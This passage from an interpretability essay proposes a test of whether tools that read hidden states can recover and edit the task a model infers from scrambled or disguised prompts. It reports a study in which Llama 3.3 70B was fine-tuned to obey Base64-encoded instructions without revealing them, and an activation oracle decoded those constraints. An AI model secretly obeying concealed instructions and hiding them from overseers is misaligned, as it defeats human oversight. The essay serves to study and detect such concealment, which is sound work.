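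|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite of the word: deep | shallow | 90 |
| Gvie the oppstoie of the wrod: deep | shallow | 65 |
| Give the French for the word: deep | profond | 4 |
| Gvie the Fnrech for the wrod: deep | profond | 8 |

The comparison between 65 and 8 per cent is the important one because both prompts are scrambled and contain the same input word, so neither the scrambling nor "deep" can explain the difference. If the second figure were 60 per cent instead of 8, the describer would probably be guessing from the format or from the word "deep". The test should use many input words, and the person judging the descriptions should not know which prompt each came from.

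The researcher should choose the layer, the token and the wording of any question using plain prompts, and then leave them unchanged. Otherwise, the researcher could keep adjusting the tool until it finds the expected task. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their describers to answer questions, even simple rewording changed the scores by about ten per cent.

The last token before the answer is a sensible place to start, since usable task vectors formed there in Li and colleagues' experiments. The hidden state should come from a layer where the answer is not yet readable, because if it already contains "shallow", the describer could infer the task by comparing "deep" with "shallow". The describing model should also be one that cannot decode the disguise. Patchscopes allows this in principle, because the second run can use a different model. Comparing descriptions from disguised prompts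 that the original model answered correctly with those from prompts it got wrong would provide a further check. If the descriptions mention opposites equally often in both groups, they may reflect what the describer inferred, or the original model may have identified the task and failed later.

In the second part of the test, the researcher changes the described task. With a natural language autoencoder, they could take the description for the scrambled French prompt, replace every mention of translating into French with finding an opposite, convert the edited text into a vector, and add it to the hidden state. If this changed the answer from "profond" to "shallow", and the same edit changed the French for "thrifty" to "wasteful", the model would have to be combining the new task with each input word. The edited text must not contain any of these answers.

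Changing "French" to "opposite" is more informative than the reverse, which might just make French words more likely. The result would be more convincing if two controls failed to produce opposites: a random vector of the same length, and a vector from editing an irrelevant detail of the description.

The researcher should also make the same edit on the plain French prompt. If the vector from the plain prompt also changes the task in the scrambled prompt, the two prompts probably share a representation that affects the answer. If it works only on the plain prompt, the model may be handling the scrambled one differently, or may have stored the task at a different token or layer. Patchscopes and activation oracles have no reconstructor, so a researcher using them would need ordinary activation patching for this step.

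None of the studies described here has run this whole test on a disguised instruction. Karvonen and colleagues come closest. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had fine-tuned to obey extra instructions in Base64 without revealing them. Each prompt contained an ordinary question and an encoded constraint on the answer. The activation oracle identified the constraint in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, a method based on the logit lens.

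This shows that an observer can often decode a disguised instruction from hidden states. But the oracle received states from the whole prompt, presumably including the encoded text, so it may have done some of the decoding itself. The main results do not include a comparison with the same constraints in plain English, so it is unclear how much of the 41 per cent failure rate is due to the encoding. They also do not report how often the oracle named a given constraint when the prompt contained a different one. The researchers did not alter the decoded constraint inside the model to see whether the answer changed.
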